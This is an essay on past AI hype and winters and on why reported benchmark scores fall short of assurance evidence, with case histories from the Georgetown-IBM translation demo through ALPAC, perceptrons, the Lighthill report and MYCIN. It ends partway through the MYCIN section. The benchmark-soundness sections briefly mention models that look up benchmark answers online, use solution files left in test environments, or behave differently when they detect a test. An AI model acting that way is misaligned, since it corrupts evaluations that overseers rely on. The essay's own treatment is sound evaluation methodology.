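# Past cycles of AI hype and winter, and how far reported performance should be trusted in assurance

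## What a reported score says and what assurance needs to know

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as translating a text or diagnosing an illness. Since the field began in the 1950s, researchers and companies have several times promoted it with results that did not carry over to ordinary use, and in some cases funders then withdrew. Anyone deciding today whether a hospital or a railway can rely on an AI system faces a smaller version of the same problem. They usually start from a performance score that someone else has reported, often with the remark that people do no better.

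Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond what the evidence supports. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, wrote in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" (quoted by the historian Thomas Haigh in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Communications of the ACM). *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines hype more strictly than everyday usage does. It treats a performance claim as supported only if the claim comes from reproducible research, holds outside the original experiment and describes the result precisely. By that definition, a correctly measured number can become hype if people repeat it without the conditions of the test.

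An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after disappointed expectations. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) attributes past winters to build-ups of hype, though only in passing. The term was already in use at a 1984 conference panel, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). On that panel, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the big government programmes collapse, every startup fails, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He thought it unlikely, but something close to it happened within about five years. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls being advised, when she finished her doctorate in 1990, to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

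The usual history of AI, which IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* tells at more length, begins with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Its leading figures expected machines with general intelligence within a generation, and governments paid for the research. Between about 1966 and 1974, a critical report ended American funding for machine translation, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little early neural networks (programs that learn from examples) could do, and the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a hostile review for the British research council. In the early 1980s companies rushed into expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules from human specialists, but the boom had collapsed by the end of the decade. The revival dates from 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition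 contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Historians dispute part of this story. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that the winter of the 1970s never happened and that the real one began in the late 1980s.

### Benchmarks and human-level claims

A benchmark, such as ImageNet, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a benchmark represents some ability and that a research community has to adopt it as a shared yardstick. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, uses GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning" through grade-school word problems, and an answer counts if it exactly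 matches the key. The score is therefore a count of matching answers, and drawing a conclusion about reasoning from it requires a further argument.

A human-level claim is a claim that a system does a task at least as well as people. It rests on a human baseline, the measured performance of particular people on the same task. Mitchell cites headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading", which were based on reading-comprehension benchmarks where the best programs had passed the human score. That score typically came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online tasks.

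### Assurance and assurance cases

Assurance means justifying, with evidence, a claim that a system will not fail harmfully more often than a stated rate. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests a rate such as "no more than once in a million demands", where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to work. Regulators want catastrophic failures of passenger aircraft to be much rarer, so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole working life of all aircraft of a given type. That life totals between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the permitted rate is about one failure in a billion hours.

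An assurance case is a document that justifies a top claim with a structured argument from evidence. It is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. For a train's automatic brake, the top claim might be that the brake fails on no more than one demand in a million. Smaller claims support it, for instance that the designers found all the ways the brake could cause harm and that the software meets its specification. Each of these rests on further claims or directly on evidence such as test records. A benchmark score, if the case includes one, is one item of evidence near the bottom, and every step from there to the top claim needs justification.

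### Four questions and an invented program

Four questions stand between a reported score and a decision to rely on the system:

1. Is the score sound?
2. Is the comparison with people fair?
3. Does it carry over to real work?
4. How rare are bad failures?

A hypothetical program reads chest X-rays for signs of a lung disease. Its makers report that it is "95% accurate, as good as specialists". They tested it on 400 X-rays, half from patients with the disease, and it got 380 right, with ten mistakes in each half. The announcement could be honest and still mislead a hospital in at least four ways.

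### Is the score sound?

A program's score depends partly on which images happen to be in the test. If the 400 images are a random sample from some larger pool, the program's accuracy on the whole pool probably lies between about 93% and 97%, and a reader couldn't be confident that it is more accurate than a rival that got 376 right. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Readers of most benchmark papers can't tell whether a reported difference would hold more broadly, because only 16.0% of those in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty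 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in the material the system learned from. A larger sample does not fix this. If 100 of the 400 X-rays came from a public collection that the makers had also used for training, the program may have memorised those answers. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes such overlap more likely.

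The program might also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose most of the diseased lungs in the test came from one chest clinic, whose X-ray machine prints a label in the corner of each image. A program that has learned to spot the label will score well without learning anything about lungs. Mitchell calls this shortcut learning. Systems that can act on a computer can take cruder shortcuts. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, warns of models that look up benchmark answers online or find solution files left in the test environment.

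### Is the comparison with people fair?

What it means to match "specialists" depends on who they were and what they had to work with. If they were three tired junior radiologists who saw compressed images on a laptop for thirty seconds each, without the patients' notes, the comparison overstates how good the program is. The comparison can also understate it. If the makers recruited the best chest radiologists in the country and gave them unlimited time, a program that equals them is better than what most hospitals have.

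Published reports often leave out the details that would settle this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle images. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, and only one of those mentions a time limit for the people who took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, lists what a reader would want: the number of human participants, their field and training if the report calls them experts, the statistical uncertainty of their score, and any important difference between their test and the model's.

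Even a careful human baseline supports only the kind of claim it was designed for. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine, and sampling adults with at least an upper secondary education so that they represent the population. That sample would suit a claim about people in general but not one about radiologists. The choice of task matters as much, because a press release could cite a comparison in which models beat people or one in which they fall short. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) notes that models scored 85–88% on a set of PhD-level science questions where experts averaged about 70%, while in one evaluation the best agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, reached only 50–70% of human performance.

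### Does it carry over to real work?

In the test, half the patients were ill. Suppose only one in a hundred is ill in the hospital's screening clinic, and the program is still right about 95% of ill patients and 95% of healthy ones. Out of 10,000 patients, it will find 95 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 who are not. Its accuracy is still 95%, but about five in six of its alarms are false because so few of the clinic's patients are ill. A program that called everybody healthy would be 99% accurate in this clinic.

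Other conditions also change in practice. The clinic has an older X-ray machine, patients move during the exposure, and doctors who have seen a run of false alarms start to ignore the real ones. Evaluators say that results have external validity if they hold under real conditions as well as in the test, and that a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. NAAIMES advises evaluators to make test conditions as close to actual use as is practical, and it notes an obstacle specific to recent models, which may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Benchmarks seldom come close to actual use. Fewer than 10% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some artificial tasks.

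### How rare are bad failures?

The program will make about 500 mistakes in those 10,000 readings. Nearly all are false alarms that lead to a second scan and some worry for the patient. Five are missed cases, and one of those patients might go home and die within the week. Each mistake counts as one wrong answer in an accuracy score. A group of Princeton researchers objects to this in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), and adds that 90% accuracy may be good enough for a system that assists a person but inadequate for one that works alone.

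Accuracy also doesn't show whether failures follow a pattern. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that does. Each task is run several times to find its success rate *p*, and (2*p* − 1)² is averaged over all tasks. The result is 1 if the system either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. Two versions of the X-ray program could both be 95% accurate but score differently. One that fails every time on the same 5% of images, say those of patients with pacemakers, scores 1. One that has a 5% chance of failing on any image scores 0.81. A hospital that knows about the pacemaker problem can send those patients to a doctor, but it has no such remedy for random failures.

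Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of rising accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, and stronger models have come out since, so the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability may well have changed. They keep harm out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time would still look good on average, and that reasoning does not depend on which models they tested.

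### A research result and an assurance claim

A researcher mostly wants to know which of two systems is better. Romero and colleagues point out that AI evaluation developed around comparing the expected performance of competing methods, and even a flawed benchmark does this fairly well. If the 400 X-rays are all a little too easy, they are too easy for both programs, and the better one will probably still score higher.

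Someone who has to vouch for a program cannot rely on its score on an easy test, because an assurance claim is about the failure rate, and an easy test makes that rate look lower than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the many recent efforts to make AI more reliable, but say that this work, even where it succeeds, "does not amount to assurance". They require a rationally justified claim that failures will stay below some bound. If that bound were one in a million, a program that is 95% accurate would exceed it 50,000 times over, because it errs once in 20 cases. Most of those errors would be harmless, so the real gap is smaller, but nobody can work out how much smaller from the score.

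How low the bound must be depends on the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with about one failure in a thousand, modest assurance with one in a million and strong assurance with one in a billion, though they call these allocations speculative. Benchmarks rarely meet the requirements for even the weakest level. To support a claim about one failure in a thousand by testing alone, testers must draw cases at random from the operational profile, which describes the situations a system will meet in use and how often each occurs, and must have a dependable way of judging every outcome. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues relied purely on random sampling, and even a random sample of exam questions does not represent a clinic's patients. For much rarer failures, the number of tests needed becomes unmanageable.

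This bar is absurdly high for most software, but assurance is normally needed only where harms are serious enough that they must be rare. If the X-ray program only decides which images a radiologist looks at first, and the radiologist reads all of them the same day, an error rate of one in 20 may be acceptable. The bound also applies to the whole system, so engineers can sometimes meet it by adding guards, which are simpler components that check or limit what a doubtful component does. How much a reported score matters therefore depends on what other checks there are between the program and the patient.

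### Which evidence bears on which question

Case histories come first because they follow episodes from a celebrated result to the withdrawal of funding, and so show which of the four questions people failed to ask at the time. Early assurance work on expert systems belongs with them, since the people doing it already had to decide how to handle programs that nobody could prove correct. The history of benchmarks comes next and addresses when a score is sound, because funders promoted shared tests partly to stop researchers from fooling themselves.

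Counts of people and money, and forecasts that were later scored, are evidence for or against the usual story of boom and winter. They give no direct evidence about any particular system, but they help set how sceptical a reader should be before looking at one. Re-tests of published claims help show whether scores are sound and whether comparisons with people were fair. Trials and field records help show whether performance carries over to real work, and they also reveal some of the more common serious failures. No trial is big enough to assess the rarest failures, so reliability theory is needed to work out what a given number of tests can establish. The advice of assurance researchers comes last because they need all of this to decide how much credit a component should get for its own reported performance.

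## Case histories: machine translation, perceptrons and the Lighthill report, 1954-1974

Machine translation was one of the first kinds of AI to receive substantial government funding, and the first to lose most of it.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". Leon Dostert of Georgetown University led the project with Cuthbert Hurd of IBM. The story made the front pages. In *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) told readers of the New York Times that the system had a vocabulary of only 250 words, but that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words it could store or languages it could translate.

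Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, reconstructs how the program worked. Its 250 dictionary entries, some only word stems or endings, covered just the sixty or so sentences that Dostert and the linguist Paul Garvin had picked. Each entry had at most two English equivalents. Six rules chose between them, or reversed the order of two words, by checking number codes that Garvin had attached to neighbouring entries. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". Its entry made the program check the code on the ending that followed, and the code on *-a* selected "angle".

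That rule reflects Russian grammar, but other codes fitted only the demonstration. The program translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" after "Vladimir" and as "constitutes" after "law", because Garvin had given the two nouns different codes. This worked for "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", but the program would also have chosen "appears" in a sentence meaning "Vladimir is the director". None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Hutchins rates the chemistry sentences more highly, because a bigger dictionary would have let the program translate many more of the same pattern, such as "TNT is produced from coal". But journalists mostly quoted the general sentences, whose codes were written for the demonstration.

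Dostert was cautious in some of his remarks. He called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flight, and told reporters that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. But he also forecast that machine translation in important areas of several languages might be achieved in five years, perhaps three. He guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with about 17 times its rules.

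No outsider tested the program before it was publicized, and other translation researchers learned of it from the newspapers. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million more, and new groups started work in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. The Georgetown researchers spent a few months examining the 1954 coding and then abandoned it. So the people with the best access to the program soon decided that it could not be extended, while the public still expected good translations within a few years.

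Harry Josselson, who ran a translation project at Wayne State University, later pointed out in *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960* (1971) that the early experimenters had guaranteed success by tailoring their dictionaries and grammars to small texts. They then wrongly concluded that they needed only a bigger dictionary and more grammar. A few unfamiliar sentences would have exposed the problem, and some demonstrators knew it. At a conference in Teddington, England, in 1961, a company founded by a former Georgetown researcher, Ariadne Lukjanow, produced excellent translations from *Pravda* but refused every request to try another Russian text. Hutchins regards that as clear deception. He doesn't accuse Dostert's team of the same, because their program did run and generated its output by rule.

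### What ALPAC measured

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting for the three agencies funding translation research, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) the following April, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) bases its findings on more measurement than anything else in these early episodes, despite its reputation as an unfair attack.

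One committee member, the psychologist John Carroll, took six English translations of passages from a Russian book about thinking machines, three made by people and three by computers. He recruited 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian and 18 people who read scientific Russian well, and each rated 144 sentences without knowing which translation a sentence came from. On a nine-point scale of intelligibility, the students' average ratings were 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for the human translations and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the machine translations. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The comparison was fair, because two of the human translations were done quickly and even the careful one averaged below 9.

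ALPAC also cited a reading test by the American Institutes for Research. People who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After a human editor had corrected the machine's output, readers were still 11% slower and their comprehension was 13% lower. The committee printed samples of four systems' translations of the same article about space biology. One listed "the maritime piglets" among the experimental animals, because the Russian for guinea pigs literally means "sea piglets". Another printed both "onion" and "bow" for a plant whose Russian name can mean either.

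The cost calculation was more ingenious, and weaker. Unedited machine translation cost $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, against $21.60 from the government's cheapest human service. But it took twice as long to read, which wasted about 80 cents of each reader's time. With *N* readers, the saving in dollars was therefore

13.97 − 0.80*N*

which turns into a loss at 18 readers. ALPAC noted that one agency sent most of its translations to 175 people, and concluded that human translation was far cheaper. That assumes that all 175 read the whole document. Elsewhere the same committee worried about translations that nobody reads. Its case against edited machine output doesn't depend on this assumption: the Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 words for such translations, more than contract translators charged, and experts judged the text worse than that of the cheapest human service.

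The committee found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the Washington employment office, which had no requests for full-time translators. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It did recommend funding linguistics as a science, better ways to evaluate translations, and machine aids such as automatic glossaries. Pierce separately proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics. He wanted the work done on a large scale because small experiments with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive".

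### The critics and the money

Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, complained that the committee had not discussed machine translation with his group or properly studied the places using it. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found some support for him at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Between 16 and 20 scientists there had regularly used unedited translations for two years and were satisfied, because the machine was quicker than the laboratory's human translators. They had chosen to use the service, so they may have been unusually tolerant readers, but their experience shows that bad translations can be useful to an expert who wants the gist. Macdonald also predicted "freely usable" machine translation within four or five years, nearly the same forecast Dostert had made 13 years earlier.

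Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects to how the committee compared old and new translations. It printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside recent samples and remarked that the old ones were more readable. This was because the old program had a dictionary made for those sentences, while the new programs were translating an article that nobody had prepared them for. The committee did call the early results "deceptively encouraging", but its comparison made a decade of work on harder material look like a decline. Hutchins also thinks the committee's figure of $20 million for government spending was too high, and that $12 or $13 million is more accurate for American translation research.

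He credits the report with ending substantial American funding for about twenty years, but by his own dates several projects had already ended. Those at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Wayne State continued until 1972 and Texas until 1975. Nelson also wrote that sponsors had been losing faith and cutting budgets for four or five years. The committee probably made it hard to restart a programme that was already shrinking.

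### The perceptron

In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, showed reporters in Washington a learning program that the US Navy had paid for. The program simulated a design he called the perceptron on an ordinary IBM 704 computer. After about fifty attempts, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", a line that The Conversation compares with recent claims about AI. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*, a second article followed on 13 July under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Rosenblatt's group later built the Mark I, a room-sized machine with 400 light sensors for taking in images.

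In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. After each wrong output, a training procedure adjusts the weights slightly. Rosenblatt and others proved that this procedure will find weights that work if any exist. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied which tasks have no such weights.

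The standard example is "exclusive or". There are two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, and the answer should be yes if exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*. The four cases require:

- inputs 0 and 0, answer no: 0 ≤ *t*
- inputs 1 and 0, answer yes: *w*₁ > *t*
- inputs 0 and 1, answer yes: *w*₂ > *t*
- inputs 1 and 1, answer no: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

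Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition. Training therefore cannot find weights and a threshold that meet all the conditions.

An extra layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, another outputs 1 if both are, and a final unit outputs 1 if the first did and the second did not. Rosenblatt's machines had a layer of detectors between the sensors and the output, but its wiring was fixed, and Minsky and Papert's theorems covered this design. For instance, such a machine needs at least one detector wired to all *n* points to tell whether an odd number of them is lit. On the Mark I, that detector would have had to be wired to all 400 sensors.

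These are proofs and they still hold. Minsky and Papert were wrong, however, in their opinion that extending the design to several trainable layers would probably be "sterile". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a practical way to train such networks, and networks with many layers are behind the present boom. Minsky and Papert had extrapolated from the limits of one layer to the limits of many, much as the Navy had extrapolated from a machine that could tell left from right to one that would be conscious. They labelled their view as an intuition, but the newspapers in 1958 attached no such caveat to the Navy's prediction.

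The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, found that interest and money were already moving from neural networks to rival approaches in the 1960s, before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. Histories often blame the book for the collapse of neural network research. The Conversation, for example, attributes the first AI winter to the perceived failure of the perceptron, but dates that winter to 1974, five years after the book.

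### Simon, Samuel and SHRDLU

The main rival was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules of logic. In 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had a program that could prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. The following year Simon told an audience of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction came true in substance in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match. In 1960, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM, Simon expected researchers to duplicate the brain's abilities to solve problems and handle information within another decade.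 He thought many of the displaced professionals would become "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers".

The proofs were correct, and the logic program had not been tailored to its theorems as Garvin's dictionary was to its sentences. The weak step was extrapolating from proving known theorems in elementary logic to managing a company. Most of the work in managing a company is finding out what the problem is, whereas a program can state the whole of a problem in elementary logic in a few symbols.

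Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM learned by playing against itself. It scored positions by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side, and adjusted the weights as it played. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. Nealey said he hadn't faced such competition in the endgame from any human being since 1954. This early claim of human-level play depended on a single game. In a rematch by mail the next year, Nealey won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then competing for the world championship, and lost all eight. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built the champion checkers program Chinook, noted that Nealey had never been a player of that class. The 1962 win still helped spread the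 idea that computers had mastered checkers, which they didn't do until the 1990s.

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, finished at MIT around 1970, seemed to answer ALPAC's complaints about language. A user typed requests in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table, and the program moved the blocks, answered questions about them and explained its actions. It could work out what "it" referred to in a sentence, and ask when it couldn't. Researchers across the field read the printed dialogue. Two decades later, Winograd told an interviewer he had worked through that dialogue carefully, line by line. He said a question close to one of the scripted ones would probably have got an answer, but the pressure was to produce a demonstration, and he never tried to make the program good enough for a stranger to use.

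SHRDLU was a much deeper program than the 1954 program, with a real grammar and a real model of its small world. But it was about as hard to judge from outside, because readers of the dialogue saw a run of successes and had no figure for how often an unrehearsed question failed. Winograd gave up on the approach after trying to extend it, and became one of its critics.

### The Lighthill report

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, wrote to James Lighthill about a review of AI. Lighthill was a mathematician at Cambridge and an authority on fluid dynamics. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he described the resulting review as an account of how the field looks to "a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion with people who worked in it. The council published the review in 1973 with comments from four other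 scientists.

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble parts. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and behaviour. He saw good work in both, mostly where researchers had built in detailed knowledge of a particular subject. He expected each to merge with its neighbouring science. Category B was the "bridge" between them, chiefly the building of robots with general abilities. He found very little in this category to justify the hopes held for it.

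Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion. If a robot can choose among ten actions at every step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans. A computer that checks a million plans a second would need about three million years to check all the twenty-step plans. One that is ten thousand times faster could handle only four more steps in the same time. Methods that work on a table with a few blocks can therefore be impractical in a kitchen, and faster computers do not fix them. This explains, without any suggestion of dishonest demonstrations, why several methods that worked on small problems had failed on larger ones. Lighthill admired SHRDLU, but he added that "one swallow does not make a summer".

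Lighthill's evidence was thinner than ALPAC's. He ran no tests, and McCarthy points out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. The historian Jon Agar found in Lighthill's papers that he later claimed expenses for 39 days of work.

*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although his report appeared to be independent. Haigh goes further, writing in Communications of the ACM that the report's specific purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. The council was also worried about cost, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Agar adds that Lighthill had a motive of his own. He had held throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and a science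 of intelligence for its own sake conflicted with that principle.

Michie replied that Lighthill was unqualified and too hasty, and that he had not consulted enough AI experts, especially abroad. Lighthill's three categories resemble a diagram Michie had drawn in a report to the council nearly a decade earlier. It showed the field as a dumb-bell, with automation at one end, computer-based study of the nervous system at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar thinks the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence.

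John McCarthy of Stanford, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", rejected Lighthill's categories. If one took them seriously, he wrote, most AI researchers would "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". He believed that AI had its own subject, the structure of information and of problem solving, whether or not brains or factories used it. Another correspondent proposed a planned Mars vehicle as a practical use for category B. This was a good example because a craft millions of miles away has to combine sight, planning and movement without waiting for instructions. The computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with Lighthill. The cognitive scientist Christopher Longuet-Higgins agreed on most points but thought Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software.

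British support for AI shrank, and textbooks usually attribute this to the Lighthill report. Haigh doubts that an attack on one controversial laboratory could have caused an international collapse, and notes that the number of American AI researchers kept growing. He writes that in 1973 Congress passed a law barring the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. Even in Edinburgh, the report's effects are hard to separate from those of local quarrels. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI there to flourish, because the university could reorganise the work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Needham, by then co-author of a new review for the council, recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

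### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been making a more general criticism since 1965, when he wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation. He argued that AI researchers kept treating an early success as the first step towards human intelligence, a mistake he later called the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

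A program's result on a restricted problem supports a forecast about the full problem only if the full problem just needs more of the same, such as more words or more rules. Often the restriction has removed what makes the problem hard. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician and early translation researcher who turned against the field's goals, gave a famous example in 1960. A boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the sentence to translate is "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that this is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit into a writing pen. Garvin's six rules used codes on neighbouring words, and adding more such rules would not supply the sizes of boxes and pens. Dostert's estimate of 100 rules failed for this kind of reason.

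Bar-Hillel went further and claimed that no existing or imaginable program would let a computer choose the right meaning of "pen" in that passage. Language models now do it routinely, by a method that neither he nor his opponents had in mind. In 1971 Josselson, who still believed in useful machine translation, thought its output would never equal a human translator's, and used the phrase "never-to-be-achieved elegance". That prediction looks far less safe today.

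Dreyfus had similar trouble with chess. He emphasized the weakness of the programs of the early 1960s, and argued that strong players zero in on the promising part of the board in a way that counting through moves could not reproduce. In 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him. He protested that he had only described the programs of the time and had never said that computers could not play chess. But his argument gave readers little reason to expect Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. The combinatorial explosion Lighthill described did not prevent this, because Deep Blue could outplay Kasparov without searching the whole game.

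So the critics argued best when they criticized the reasoning of the day, and worst when they concluded from its flaws that machines could not do a task. A first success doesn't show how hard the rest of a task is. The rest may be impossible with the current method, or it may be easy with another. Inferring from a failed demonstration that computers can't do a task is therefore Dostert's mistake in the opposite direction.

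### How much weight the cases can bear

The documents from these episodes are good enough to show where the reasoning went wrong. Dostert generalized from chosen sentences to general text, and newspapers in 1962 generalized from one opponent to the strongest players. An assessor can check a new claim for the same error by asking who chose the test material, whether anyone tried the system on something else, and what the test left out. ALPAC did this, and its measurements have held up better than any of the forecasts.

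Historians remember these cases because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate what share of bold claims fail. Few people write about the hype around databases, but Haigh observes in Communications of the ACM that people made equally excessive promises in the same period about databases, computer graphics and communication by computer, and that the technology eventually surpassed them.

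The cases also don't establish why funders withdrew. The translation sponsors were cutting back before ALPAC reported, money was moving away from neural networks before Minsky and Papert published, and the Science Research Council had its own reasons for asking Lighthill to report. Showing that disappointed expectations caused a cut would require evidence of what officials would have done if they had not been disappointed. Agar's archival work comes closest to providing this, and it mostly shows that the council had a fair idea of the answer it wanted from Lighthill.

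## Case history: expert systems and the first assurance work on AI, 1976-1993

Lighthill had seen the most promise in programs that contained detailed knowledge of one subject. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University turned this approach into a general method. His group interviewed specialists, wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules, ran the rules on test cases, and went back to the specialist whenever the program made a mistake. Feigenbaum believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a good professional, and he still holds this view, according to Communications of the ACM.

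### How an expert system works

MYCIN, the best known of the Stanford programs, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Two invented rules, simpler than its real ones, show how it reasoned:

- Rule 1: if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then the patient has meningitis (0.7).
- Rule 2: if the patient has meningitis and the symptoms began at least a week ago, then the cause is tuberculosis (0.5).

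The number after each rule is its certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion. To test whether the cause was tuberculosis, it would search for a rule with that conclusion and find rule 2. That rule requires meningitis, so MYCIN would go to rule 1 and prompt the doctor to say whether the patient had a fever and a stiff neck. If the doctor answered yes to both, it would conclude meningitis with a certainty of 0.7 and then prompt the doctor for when the symptoms began. If they had begun ten days earlier, it would multiply 0.7 by 0.5 and give tuberculosis a certainty of 0.35.

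When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

Two weak rules of 0.1 each therefore gave 0.19. MYCIN disregarded conclusions of 0.2 or less, so these two rules alone could not put an infection on its list. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's developers admit that certainty factors were not probabilities, and that their attempt to derive them from probability theory was flawed. The experts' numbers mixed the strength of the evidence with the importance of acting on it. This did less damage than one might expect, because changing a factor from 0.7 to 0.8 made little difference to the advice.

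The part of MYCIN that chained rules together contained no medical knowledge, so the developers could remove the medical rules, call the rest EMYCIN, and use it to build advisory programs on electronics, tax and software. A user could type "why" at any question and see the rule that the program was evaluating. But MYCIN contained no knowledge beyond its rules. When John McCarthy deliberately entered a sample of amniotic fluid, the liquid around a baby in the womb, as coming from a male patient, the program accepted the information.

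### The blind test of MYCIN

An early test of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, fixed the first problem. A doctor who did not know MYCIN's rules for meningitis picked ten difficult cases with various causes from a county hospital's records. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism, which is when a doctor has to start treatment.

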